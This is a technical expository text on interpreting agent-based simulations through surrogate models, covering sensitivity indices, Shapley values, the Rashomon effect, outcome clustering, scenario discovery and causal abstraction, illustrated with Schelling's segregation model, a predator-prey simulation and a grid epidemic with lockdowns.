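In the last example, a · b, neither input changes the average of Y by itself. If a is fixed at 3, Y becomes 3b, which averages to zero, and the same is true for any other value of a, so the first-order index of a is 0. But if b is fixed at 3, Y is 3a and varies a great deal, and averaging over all values of b gives a total index of 1 for a. A researcher who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that neither input matters.

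Interactions also dominated the fox simulation, accounting for 69 percent of the variance. The energy a bandicoot gains from eating had a first-order index of 7.6 percent and a total index of 45.9 percent, the highest of any parameter. The straight-line method gave the same parameter 0.09 percent and ranked the hunting quota for foxes first. Its results suggested that predators determine whether the species coexist, while the Sobol indices pointed to the prey's food supply and metabolism. The Sobol indices are the better evidence here, since the straight-line formula captured only about 13 percent of the variance. The neural-network surrogate used to calculate the Sobol indices predicted 80 percent of outcomes correctly. Chance variation between identical runs limited any model to about 90 percent.

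### Impurity scores and Shapley values

A random forest has its own importance score. Each split in a decision tree sorts the runs into two groups, and the fitting procedure picks the split that makes the groups as uniform as possible. Impurity measures how mixed a group is. It is usually the variance for numerical results and often the Gini index for yes-or-no results. The Gini index is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of runs with result k, so an even mixture scores 0.5 and a uniform group scores 0.

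Suppose four runs gave results of 0, 0, 10 and 10, which have a variance of 25. If splitting the runs by whether density is above 0.5 separates the zeros from the tens, the variance within each group falls to zero, and the drop of 25 counts toward density's total. A parameter's mean decrease in impurity is the sum of its drops across all the trees, weighted by how many runs each split affected.

The impurity score takes almost no extra computation. Saves and colleagues warn that it can favour parameters with many distinct values, because trees have more places to split on them. In their version of Schelling's model, trees can split on density anywhere between 0.01 and 1, but they can split on the number of kinds of agent, which runs from 2 to 5, in only three places. The score also depends on how the trees are built, so two forests that made identical predictions could have different impurity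 scores, although their Sobol indices would be the same.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In machine learning, under the name SHAP, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction for a single run. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are fixed at their actual values. With these weights, the share of input i is the change in the average prediction when i is fixed, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be fixed one at a time. The shares always add up to the difference between this run's prediction and the average prediction.

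If a model predicts a · b, then at a = 2 and b = 3 the prediction is 6, while the average prediction is 0. Revealing a first leaves the average at 0, because b still averages to zero. Revealing b then raises it to 6, so b gets all the credit. In the other order, a gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input 3.

Unlike Sobol indices, Shapley values have a sign. For a − 2b at a = 1 and b = 1, the share of a is 1 and the share of b is −2. But researchers commonly rank parameters by averaging the absolute Shapley values over many runs, which removes the sign. The relative sizes also differ. In a + 2b, if a and b have the same distribution, the average absolute Shapley value of b is twice that of a, while its Sobol index is four times that of a.

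The choice of method can also change how important an input looks. Saves and colleagues built a surrogate of a simulator for a hybrid-electric airliner, with a typical error of 1.42 percent in the fuel burned. One of its 12 inputs was the electrical layout, which had 17 options in no natural order. For the same surrogate, the layout looked notably more important by average Shapley values than by a score based on how far the average prediction moves from one option to another. The researchers trusted the Shapley values more, which treat ordered and unordered inputs alike.

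### Ranking the parameters of Schelling's model

The same researchers tried 16 kinds of surrogate on Schelling's model. They fitted each one on 50 of their 200 settings and tested it on the other 150, for both dispersion and whether the simulation settles. For settling they used a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Six of the 16 did as follows:

| Surrogate | Typical error (RMSE), dispersion | Score for settling |
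|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial data tables | 4.31 | 0.86 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 6.35 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 6.86 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian process | 8.22 | 0.87 |
| Linear formula | 8.56 | 0.82 |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.75 | 0.30 |

The errors for dispersion are large. Dispersion averaged about 7.6 over all thousand runs, and even the best surrogate had a typical error of more than half that. This is probably partly because dispersion becomes very high in nearly empty cities, and squaring the errors gives those cases a lot of weight.

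In the random forest, the intolerance threshold ranked first by impurity for predicting whether the simulation settles, and density ranked first for predicting dispersion. Grid size mattered little. The researchers then scored the nearest-neighbour model by average absolute Shapley values, and most of the parameters seemed to matter.

This comparison is weak evidence that a ranking depends on the choice of surrogate, because the researchers changed the surrogate and the importance method at the same time. The nearest-neighbour model also had the worst error of all 16 models for dispersion and the second-worst score for settling. It predicts by averaging the results of the runs most similar across all five settings, so even a setting that has no effect in the simulator can change which runs it averages. Its Shapley values therefore partly reflect how it selects neighbours. The Gaussian process's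 ranking, also based on Shapley values, agreed with the forest's.

They then compared the Shapley rankings of all 16 surrogates and found two families. One contained the Gaussian process, the closely related radial basis functions, the random forest, TabPFN, and the linear and quadratic formulas, and the other contained the remaining ten. They concluded from this that their explanations mostly described the surrogates, not Schelling's model.

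That seems too pessimistic about the first family. Its six members include the three most accurate surrogates for dispersion and the four most accurate for settling. Across all 16, surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar Shapley values, with a correlation of about 0.85. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from bad fits, and a bad fit is already a reason to ignore a surrogate's ranking. One exception is a polynomial method in the second family, which had the fourth-lowest error for dispersion.

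A ranking on which the good surrogates agree can also mislead about segregation. The dispersion ratio compares unlike neighbours with like ones, but it counts empty cells as unlike and each agent as one of its own like neighbours. Suppose two kinds of agent are placed at random, and each looks at the eight cells around it before anybody moves. At a density of 0.1, an agent has on average 1.4 like neighbours, including itself, and 7.6 unlike or empty cells, a ratio of about 5.4. At a density of 0.9, it has 4.6 and 4.4, a ratio of just under 1. Density therefore has a large effect on this measure even if no agent ever moves, so its first place in the ranking for dispersion may be weak evidence of how segregation comes about.

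### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Two surrogates can fit equally well and still rank the parameters differently. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers can now list or represent all the near-best models of certain types, such as decision trees, and that for many datasets these models differ greatly from one another.

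Because equally accurate models can rank inputs differently, whoever publishes a model has some control over the explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability". It measures the risk by taking all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one and finding the input that the largest share of them rank near the top. The further that share is below 100 percent, the more freedom an analyst has to choose a convenient explanation without giving up accuracy. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) looks at models that predict from gene activity, a field where equally accurate models are already well established to pick out different genes. It argues that the options an analyst tries when tuning the model help determine which genes are reported.

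Equally accurate models can easily rank inputs differently when those inputs are correlated. Suppose y equals a, but in the available data b is always almost the same as a. A model that uses only a and a model that uses only b will predict equally well, but they will rank the two inputs in opposite order. Patient records and gene data contain many such pairs.

Simulation experiments have much less of this problem, because the researcher chooses the inputs and can vary a and b separately. The model that relies on b then starts making mistakes. Accuracy even puts a limit on how far the Sobol indices of a surrogate can stray. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of E[Y | Xᵢ], the quantity whose variance goes into the first-order index, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the surrogate over the sampled ranges. If the inputs are independent, then

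| σᵢ(surrogate) − σᵢ(simulator) | ≤ ε

In the example a + 2b, σ is 1 for a and 2 for b. A surrogate with an error of 0.1 must have a σ between 0.9 and 1.1 for a and between 1.9 and 2.1 for b. No surrogate with an error below 0.5 can rank a above b, whatever its internal structure. The same limit applies to average absolute Shapley values, but not to impurity scores, which depend on how the trees are built.

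The Rashomon effect is therefore a minor worry for Sobol and Shapley rankings when a surrogate is very accurate. This is true of the leading inputs of the airliner surrogate, which has an error of 1.42 percent. The Schelling surrogates, however, have errors between 4 and 12 on a quantity that averages 7.6, so the limit rules out very little for them.

Researchers have some remedies when they can't make a surrogate more accurate. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* describes a method called model class reliance, which finds an input's highest and lowest importance among the near-best models. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting one number. Saves and colleagues suggest keeping the surrogates whose explanations agree with those of other accurate surrogates. This helps, but surrogates trained on the same 50 settings could all miss the same feature of the simulator and so agree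 on a wrong explanation. It would be safer to run the simulator again at settings where the surrogates disagree.

It may also help to start with a simple model. Rudin argues that very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy tabular data. In the Schelling study, a quadratic polynomial came second of 16 for dispersion, and Saves and colleagues recommend beginning with transparent models of that kind.

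### Why a score can still be informative

The best argument for rankings is that the experimenter sets the inputs. In ordinary data, a high score might only reflect a correlation. If dense cities also had more tolerant residents, density could appear to affect segregation when the cause was tolerance. In a simulation experiment, the researcher draws density independently of tolerance, so the two can't be confused in this way. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Sobol indices don't in general distinguish causes from confounded variables, but proves that its own measure of causal influence can be expressed in terms of them when the inputs are independent.

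If the surrogate is accurate, a high total index for density shows that changing the density changes the simulated result. This is a small part of understanding why the result happens, because it concerns what would happen if a cause were different. A total index of zero means that the parameter makes no difference anywhere in the sampled range, whatever values the other parameters take, so the researcher can ignore it.

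Whether anyone can interpret the surrogate also matters little for ranking parameters. In *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations*, Angione, Silverman and Yaneske (2020) compared nine machine-learning methods on a simulation of social care in the UK, in which relatives decide how much care they can give. They argue that a surrogate can help people understand the original model "regardless of the interpretability of the surrogate itself". On this view, a neural network speeds up sensitivity analyses that modellers under time pressure would otherwise cut short or skip. They say it can't replace the simulator, and that anyone who wants to test its assumptions against new evidence should go back to the original.

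De Bosscher, Mohammadi Ziabari and Sharpanskykh (2023) make a bolder claim in *A comprehensive study of agent-based airport terminal operations*. They fitted several surrogates to a detailed simulation of an airport terminal, applied a range of interpretation methods, and concluded that the combination is an effective way to explain how such systems behave. When they examined what affects passengers' spending on shopping and food, they found that poor staffing, together with very full flights, disrupted the journeys of passengers on later flights, who then had less free time and spent less.

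That is a good explanation, but it goes well beyond a ranking. A score for staffing shows that spending depends on staffing, but not that lost free time is the step in between. That knowledge comes from the simulator, and to find it a researcher has to know how passengers move through the terminal or analyse waiting time as another output. De Bosscher and colleagues also pass on a warning from earlier airport research that an analyst can infer causal links that don't exist, and that combining several methods helps to guard against this.

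### Direction, order and feedback

A ranking doesn't show whether increasing a parameter raises or lowers the result, but this is the easiest of its omissions to recover. Borgonovo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis*, separate four questions about an agent-based model: whether its results are robust, which elements matter most, how they interact, and which way the result moves when an element changes. For the last question they propose a different tool, based on individual conditional expectation plots. To make one, a researcher takes the settings of a single run, changes one parameter across its range, and draws the predicted result as a curve, then repeats this for many other runs. For a · b, the curves for a are straight lines with slope b, some rising and some falling. Their average is flat, so a plot of the average alone would hide the effect of a.

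The curves often show that increasing a parameter can raise or lower the output, depending on the parameter's current value or on other parameters. In the airliner study, sweeping the wings further back saved fuel up to about 30 degrees and increased fuel use beyond that. In the fox simulation, coexistence was most likely when foxes gained about 25 units of energy from a kill, and less likely at higher or lower values. Opening more land to hunting helped the two species coexist when bandicoots gained plenty of energy from eating, but made coexistence less likely when they gained little. Someone advising a wildlife agency would need to know about this reversal much more than about hunting land's second place in the ranking.

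The order of events is harder to get from scores, because an index connects the settings at the start of a run to the result at the end. Researchers can calculate the indices at every time step instead, and might find that density matters early in a run and tolerance later. But these rankings still don't show which agent's move led to which. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly argues that Sobol indices are useful for dividing influence among parameters but don't reveal how the behaviour of an agent-based model is organised.

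Two programs can have the same scores even though only one contains feedback. The first starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with b + x/2. The value of x becomes b, then 1.5b, then 1.75b, and settles at 2b. The program then adds a. The second program doubles b and adds a. Both return a + 2b, so they have the same Sobol indices, 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, and the same Shapley values and plots. A perfect surrogate would also be the same function for both.

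Schelling's explanation of segregation depends on this kind of feedback, because each counter that moves can make others discontented. A table that scores the threshold and the density correctly omits this feedback, and a reader could easily suppose that each counter moves just once to suit itself. To tell the two small programs apart, someone would have to read their code or interrupt them partway. If the first program is stopped after its first round and a is then added, it returns a + b.

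## What does clustering a simulation's outcomes show?

A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in a single result is due to one parameter. Modellers often care more about the kinds of outcome a simulator can produce, such as a mixed, partly divided or fully segregated city. Outcome clustering sorts the runs into groups with similar results, and a further step identifies which settings lead to each group.

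### From runs to groups

Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, applied the procedure to a simulated tumour spheroid, a small ball of cancer cells. Each cell moves, divides and dies at rates that depend on the nutrient around it, and the ball usually develops a core of dead cells. The study had five steps:

1. Run the simulator. They varied ten parameters, two at a time, between half and twice their usual values. With 45 pairs, 121 combinations for each pair and ten repeats, this took 54,450 runs.
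2. Summarise each run as a list of numbers. One version counted dead cells, and living cells at three stages of division, every hour for ten days, which gave 964 numbers. Another recorded the final density of living cells in each of 625 squares.
3. Shorten the list. Principal components analysis replaces the numbers with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between runs as possible. Three were enough.
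4. Group the runs by a method called k-means.
5. Compare the settings found in different groups.

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each run to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its runs, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries to make this sum small:

Σⱼ Σ₍ᵢ in group j₎ ‖zᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here zᵢ is the shortened list for run i and μⱼ is the centre of group j. The smallest possible sum shrinks as k grows and reaches zero when every run has its own group, so researchers look for the point after which extra groups reduce it only a little. Rohr and Nardini found that four or five groups were adequate and chose four.

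The groups differed mainly in the size of the dead core. In a smaller experiment with two parameters, the outcome depended mostly on the nutrient level at which cells stop dividing. The core was largest and formed earliest when this level was below 0.232, and was smallest when it was above 0.606. In the full experiment, four parameters differed clearly between most pairs of groups. The same four had the highest Sobol indices, so clustering added little to the ranking of parameters. However, it also identified which parameter values give which kind of tumour, which Sobol indices can't do.

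Repeat runs landed in the usual group for their setting 99.6 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the grouping is repeatable, but the design of the experiment probably raised this figure, because in 36 of the 45 pairs the most influential parameter stayed at its usual value throughout.

Researchers can also cluster outcomes with methods other than k-means. A self-organising map arranges its groups on a small grid so that neighbouring cells hold similar cases. *COMPLEX-IT* (2020), a software platform for social research, includes both this method and k-means. DBSCAN finds regions where many runs lie close together. *Is the Juice Worth the Squeeze?* (2020), a review of machine learning in agent-based modelling, describes a study of regional economies in which the researchers preferred DBSCAN because it doesn't require the number of groups in advance. It does require the researcher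 to set the distance within which runs count as close.

### Scenario discovery

Policy analysts call the search for the settings behind a kind of outcome scenario discovery. Any classifier can do it, but many analysts use the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, because its answer is a short list of ranges. PRIM draws a box around all the settings and trims one side at a time, so that runs of interest make up a growing share of what remains. Two scores describe the box:

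coverage = runs of interest in the box / all runs of interest

density = runs of interest in the box / all runs in the box

Trimming usually raises density and lowers coverage, and the analyst decides where to stop.

Greeven, Kraan and colleagues (2016), in *The Emergence of Climate Change Mitigation Action by Society*, used PRIM on an agent-based model in which five governments, each with 100 citizens, negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions. They ran 1,000 settings 100 times each and picked out those in which cumulative emissions fell by more than 35 percent by 2100, rather than clustering the outcomes. Using PRIM, they traced this outcome to three conditions: the climate and economy are highly sensitive to emissions, disasters make people want to cut emissions, and governments negotiate cooperatively.

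A single cut-off does not capture how a run reached its final value. Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, proposed first grouping the runs by their whole history. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, applied this to a fictional protest movement, using a simulator that tracks totals of people rather than individual agents. They sorted 1,000 runs into five groups and gave each group a name and a short story. In the "Waves" group, protests flare up, die down and return. The only two conditions in its box were a sharp trigger and new protesters who tire quickly. The box had a coverage of 0.67 and a density of 0.82.

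The "Intensity" group, with 70 runs of sustained protest, came out much worse, with a coverage of 0.51 and a density of 0.27. Its box held about 130 runs, only about 36 of them from the group. In the story, these conditions drive sustained protest, but nearly three in four runs under them fell outside the group, so readers of such a story also need the density.

### What the groups depend on

A group can only reflect differences that the summary records. *Space Matters* (2018) measures the results of Schelling's model with three indices, partly because each captures something different. One is the dissimilarity index, which for districts i is

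D = ½ Σᵢ | aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B |

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of each kind in district i, and A and B are the totals. Suppose a street has four districts of equal size, two occupied by stars and two by zeros. D is 1 whether the order is star, star, zero, zero or star, zero, star, zero. Moran's I, another of the three, measures whether neighbouring districts resemble each other, and it is 0.33 for the first street and −1 for the second. Clustering on D alone would put the two streets in the same group.

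Board size can also affect the outcome. *Schelling's Segregation Model* (2007) finds that the large blocks seen on an 8-by-8 board don't appear on a 100-by-100 board, which has only local clumps. A summary based on immediate neighbours could easily miss this difference.

The choice of distance needs as much care. Suppose run A ends with 55 percent like neighbours after 40 rounds, run B with 85 percent after 45 rounds, and run C with 55 percent after 60 rounds. If the distance uses the raw numbers, with the shares written as 0.55 and 0.85, A is about 5 from B and 20 from C, so A groups with B. The shares barely affect the distance because they are such small numbers. If the researcher first divides each measure by its standard deviation, say 0.15 for the share and 200 for the rounds, A is about 2 from B and 0.1 from C, so A groups with C.

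To compare histories, many researchers use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two series before measuring the distance between them. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 have a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41, but a warped distance of zero. Warping is useful if only the shape matters, but because it can hide differences in timing, it is a mistake to use it when studying when the protest will start.

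The number of groups is often chosen to suit readers. Steinmann and colleagues chose five for the protest movement after examining the later steps of the analysis, and cited advice to use between four and six scenarios, because people tend to read three as high, medium and low, and seven is close to the limit of working memory. These are sensible reasons, but they concern readers and are not evidence that the simulated movement has five kinds of behaviour.

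Finally, the groups depend on which settings the researcher samples. In the simulation of foxes and bandicoots, Saves and colleagues found that both species died out in 60 percent of runs, only the bandicoots survived in 27 percent, and both survived in 13 percent. A decision tree then identified where extinction was likely, for example when hunters could use more than about 31 percent of the grassland and their quota for bandicoots was above 18 percent. After the researchers narrowed the ranges to avoid such regions, the shares were 16, 26 and 58 percent, although the simulation's rules had not changed. Steinmann and colleagues therefore warn that the size of a group does not show how likely that outcome is in the real world.

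The choice of which parameter settings to simulate can also determine whether a cluster appears at all. *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* (2009) reports that when the two kinds of resident are equally numerous, the city goes directly from random to segregated as residents demand more neighbours of their own kind. When one kind is a minority, intermediate demands produce a mixed pattern, and the range of demands that do so widens as the minority shrinks. Simulations run only with equal numbers would miss this mixed pattern.

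### One outcome, several mechanisms

Even if the researcher made all these choices well, a group could still contain runs that reached similar outcomes in different ways. *A modular modelling framework for hypotheses testing in the simulation of urbanisation* (2015) calls this the many-to-one side of the relation between process and pattern, and traces the idea, known as equifinality, to the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy.

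Unequal numbers, for example, are only one way to get a mixed city. *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) produces segregated patches beside integrated ones by giving residents different levels of tolerance. In *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*, Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues obtained strongly mixed patterns by letting social factors other than racial bias affect where people move. So we can't tell from a mixed city which of these processes produced it.

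The general argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that mechanisms A and B give every possible outcome Y with the same probability:

P(Y | A) = P(Y | B)

A group label is something the analyst calculates from the outcome, so write it as g(Y). Then

P(g(Y) | A) = P(g(Y) | B)

Each label is equally likely under A and B, so it is no evidence for either. Changing the summary, the distance or the number of groups only changes g, so it doesn't help distinguish A from B. Neither does collecting a million more runs or replacing the clustering with a neural network.

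If two mechanisms produce similar but not identical outcomes, a better summary of those outcomes may distinguish them. Schelling's two rules gave similar average neighbourhoods, but under the second, every counter moved until it had at least three neighbours of its own kind. Under the first, a counter with one like neighbour and one unlike neighbour can stay where it is, so finding one on a finished board would rule out the second rule.

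### Two segregated boards

In this constructed example of the harder case, the outcomes are identical. Two simulated cities each start with 69 stars and 69 zeros scattered at random over Schelling's 208 squares. In the first city, residents move by his original rule until everyone is content. In the second, an official assigns everyone a square and nobody may refuse. The official's plan happens to match the first city's final map exactly.

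Every measure of segregation is the same for the two maps, so any clustering of final maps puts them in one group. *Solving Stochastic Inverse Problems in Embedding Space* (2025) describes a more sophisticated method, which recovers the residents' threshold in Schelling's model from the finished pattern, assuming that a rule like his produced it. This method would estimate the same threshold for both cities, although the residents' preferences had no effect in the second city.

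If the residents of both cities are made fully tolerant and the simulations are run again from the scattered start, the outcomes differ. In the first city nobody is discontented, so nobody moves, and on average about half of a resident's neighbours are of the same kind. In the second city the official still carries out the plan, and the map is as segregated as before. The two cities now belong in different groups because only the first city's segregation depended on what residents wanted.

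The researcher has to change the tolerance before the clusters form. Once the simulation has finished, everyone is already content or has no choice, so making people more tolerant moves nobody in either city.

Clustering whole histories would separate the cities if the official moved everyone at once, because segregation in the first city builds up move by move. But an official who moved people one by one, in the same order as in the first city, would reproduce its history too.

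Scenario discovery has an advantage here because it uses the settings as well as the outcomes. If the researcher had sampled many levels of tolerance, a classifier would show that tolerance determines the group in the first city and makes no difference in the second. Greeven and colleagues also treated rival mechanisms as settings, using a switch to select either cooperative negotiations or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by letting the other do the work. Changing the switch can show whether the choice of mechanism affects the simulated result, but only among the mechanisms the modellers included. It can't show how real governments negotiate. Formal tests of interventions extend the approach to changes inside a model.

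### One setting, several outcomes

The opposite problem arises when runs of the same setting fall into different groups by chance. In 16 of the 200 settings of Schelling's model that Saves and colleagues tried, the simulation settled in only some of the repetitions. A classifier that assigns such a setting to one group will be wrong some of the time, however well it is trained.

Averaging the repetitions before clustering, as Greeven and colleagues did, gives smoother results but can create an outcome that no run produced. If half the runs at one setting end with 50 percent like neighbours and half with 90 percent, the average is 70 percent. Clustering would then group that setting with moderately segregated cities.

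In the fox simulation, Saves and colleagues measured how far chance limits prediction by counting how many of the repeated runs at each setting matched their median outcome. The share was 95.3 percent in the first experiment, with five repeats, and 89.6 percent in the second, with twenty. A fall is unsurprising given the second experiment's narrower ranges, but some of it may come from the number of repeats, because a simulator looks more predictable than it is when there are few. For example, if two outcomes are equally likely, nobody can predict a run correctly more than half the time, but on average 69 percent of five runs will match their own majority, against 59 percent of twenty.

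A better practice is to record the probability of each group at each setting. Saves and colleagues did this in their later analysis, using the surrogate to estimate the probability of coexistence. The boundary between regimes lies where this probability is near one half, and a map of only the most common outcome does not show how wide that boundary is.

### Regimes and patterns

Clustering can still help with explanation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out that identifying a mechanism requires first specifying the phenomenon it is supposed to produce. Clusters help with that. Someone who knows that Schelling's model has a mixed regime, and roughly where it begins and ends, can ask why a smaller minority allows mixed neighbourhoods, which is a better question than why cities segregate. They can then look for the answer in individual moves near the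 regime's boundary.

*Reading Between the Boxes*, a thesis on how households and firms adapt to climate change in a simulated coastal economy, uses scenario discovery in this way. It maps the system's states, like a phase diagram of ice, water and steam, and looks for tipping points along the borders. The map shows a modeller where to look, but the explanation has to come from the model's rules. In the tumour study, for example, a large dead core is associated with cells that keep dividing when nutrient is scarce. The rules suggest that this is because more cells use up more of the nutrient, and the cells in the middle starve.

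Ecologists can narrow down the possible mechanisms by checking whether a simulation reproduces several observed patterns at once, preferably at different scales. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) sets this out as a general strategy. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* gives the example of voles and other small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Many mechanisms could produce a cycle, but fewer could also reproduce how the cycles change with weather, latitude and type of predator, or how the animals behave when crowded.

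If each pattern independently ruled out three-quarters of the wrong mechanisms, three patterns would leave only one in 64 of them. Real patterns overlap, so the gain is usually smaller. In Schelling's experiments, the average share of like neighbours and the number of counters with no unlike neighbours rose together, so matching both provides little more evidence for a mechanism than matching one.

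*Not one Brexit*, a study of Scottish cattle farming, uses the method to investigate the "disappearing middle", the decline of medium-sized farms. Its model includes four candidate mechanisms, among them whether a farmer has a successor and whether people farm for leisure. Each can be switched on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Four combinations remained after comparison with the observed pattern, and the study ran its Brexit scenarios on all of them.

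Models that fit the past equally well (known as equifinality) may respond differently to a new policy. In *Assessing model equifinality for robust policy analysis in complex socio-environmental systems*, Williams, Guikema and colleagues (2020) warn that modellers who ignore equifinality when fitting a model may misjudge the range of effects a policy could have. They propose searching for versions of a model that fit well but differ as much as possible.

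The most useful patterns show how a system responds to different conditions. Comparing maps of many cities with different levels of tolerance might distinguish the two constructed cities, which a single map can't do, because segregation would vary with tolerance only where residents choose their homes. This comparison would fail if officials segregated most strictly where residents were least tolerant.

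## Does an accurate surrogate respond correctly when the system is changed?

The two segregated cities looked identical, but they differed once a researcher made their residents tolerant and ran both simulations again. Most policy questions call for experiments like this, such as simulating what would happen if the city closed its schools or subsidised mixed housing. When the simulator is slow, people would like to run these experiments on a surrogate instead. A surrogate is useful for this only if its output changes as the simulator's would, and a low error on held-out runs is weak evidence of that.

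### Why a good fit is not enough

Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, give an example from chemistry. Chemists often set the amount of catalyst as a fixed fraction of the reactant, so experiments with more reactant also contain more catalyst. Suppose the rate of a reaction is r · c, where r is the amount of reactant and c the amount of catalyst, and c is always a tenth of r. Three formulas then fit every experiment perfectly:

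r · c  0.1 r²  10 c²

When the reactant r is 1 and the catalyst c is 0.1, the true rate, rc, and the two surrogates, 0.1 r² and 10 c², all equal 0.1. If a chemist doubles the reactant and leaves the catalyst alone, the true rate becomes 0.2, but 0.1 r² gives 0.4 and 10 c² still gives 0.1. Held-out experiments can't reveal these errors because they also use a tenth as much catalyst as reactant.

Researchers who run a simulator can avoid this particular problem by varying r and c separately, but they can't sample every value of every parameter. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* that many functions agree everywhere inside the training range and differ outside it, so no amount of data from inside the range can determine the response outside. This limits climate surrogates in conditions outside their training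 range.

A change can also be new to a surrogate even when its training data included every parameter value. Someone might train a surrogate on epidemics with high infection rates and others with low ones, but never on an epidemic whose rate drops halfway through, as in a lockdown.

### When two causal models agree

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard mathematics for such changes. A structural causal model lists the variables of a system and gives each one a function that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

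Setting X to x differs from selecting the cases where X happens to equal x. Storms are common on days when a barometer's needle is low, but forcing the needle low, written do(needle = low), does not change the chance of a storm, because the needle is not an input to the function that determines the weather.

An agent-based model fits this form. Its variables are the parameters and every agent's state at every step, its functions are the agents' rules, and its noise is the program's random numbers. Changing a rule counts as an intervention if the modeller includes a variable that selects the rule. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) concludes that answering what-if questions about these models is a causal problem, not a purely statistical one.

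A surrogate usually has far fewer variables than its simulator, so comparing the two takes a pair of translations. The map τ turns a detailed state into a summary, such as the number of people infected. The map ω turns an intervention on the simulator into the corresponding intervention on the surrogate. The surrogate is an exact causal abstraction of the simulator if, for every intervention ι in a chosen set,

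τ(M_ι) = M′_ω(ι)

Here M_ι is the simulator after intervention ι, and M′_ω(ι) is the surrogate after the translated intervention ω(ι). Intervening on the simulator and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then applying the translated intervention to the surrogate. When the models involve chance, both orders must give every summary the same probability.

Hardly any surrogate will meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short:

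abstraction error = E_ι [ d( τ(M_ι), M′_ω(ι) ) ]

The function d measures the distance between two probability distributions, and E_ι is an average over the interventions, weighted towards those the researcher cares about most.

The condition can fail however well the surrogate is trained. Suppose a disease spreads on a grid, each infected cell infects each of its four neighbours with probability 0.3 per step, and τ is the number of infected cells. A solid five-by-five block of infected cells has 20 healthy neighbours and infects six of them on average in the next step. If the 25 infected cells are far apart, they have 100 healthy neighbours and infect 30 on average. Since τ is 25 in both cases, no surrogate that receives only τ can predict both outcomes correctly.

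### A lockdown on a lattice

In 2024, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, trained surrogates to minimise the abstraction error and compared them with surrogates trained in the usual way. Their simulator is a small agent-based epidemic on a square grid, with one agent in each cell. All agents update together at each step:

1. A susceptible agent with k infected neighbours, among the four adjacent cells, becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.
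2. An infected agent recovers with probability β.
3. A recovered agent becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

With α = 0.3 and two infected neighbours, the chance of infection is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. A lockdown beginning between step 5 and step 10 sets α to zero for five steps, so nobody catches the disease during those steps.

The summary τ counts the susceptible, infected and recovered agents at each step. Dyer and colleagues tried three families of surrogate to predict these counts:

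- The *equations* are the textbook ones for an epidemic in a well-mixed population, with no grid and no neighbours. The infected share I changes at the rate αIS − βI, where S is the susceptible share.
- The *recurrent network* is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It contains no epidemiology.
- The *hybrid* passes the output of the equations through a recurrent network.

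The same α has different effects on a grid and in a well-mixed population, so the simulator's parameters cannot be copied directly into the surrogate. For ω, another small neural network learned the translation during training.

Every surrogate was trained in two ways, each time on 1,000 simulator runs. In the ordinary training set, α, β, γ and the initial share of infected agents varied from run to run, but the three rates stayed constant within a run. The other set also included lockdowns. The table gives the median over five repeats of the mean squared error, in units of 0.1, on 1,000 intervention tests and on ordinary runs without lockdowns.

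| Surrogate | Training | Error, intervention tests | Error, ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | ordinary | 22.4 | 4.36 |
| Equations | with lockdowns | 8.15 | 18.4 |
| Recurrent network | ordinary | 49.4 | 2.95 |
| Recurrent network | with lockdowns | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Hybrid | ordinary | 18.5 | 2.52 |
| Hybrid | with lockdowns | 3.35 | 3.59 |

Training with lockdowns cut the hybrid's error on the intervention tests from 18.5 to about 3.4 and raised its error on ordinary runs by only about 1. A researcher who relied on the usual held-out test would have chosen the hybrid with ordinary training because it had the lowest error of all on ordinary runs, even though its error on the intervention tests was more than five times that of the hybrid trained with lockdowns.

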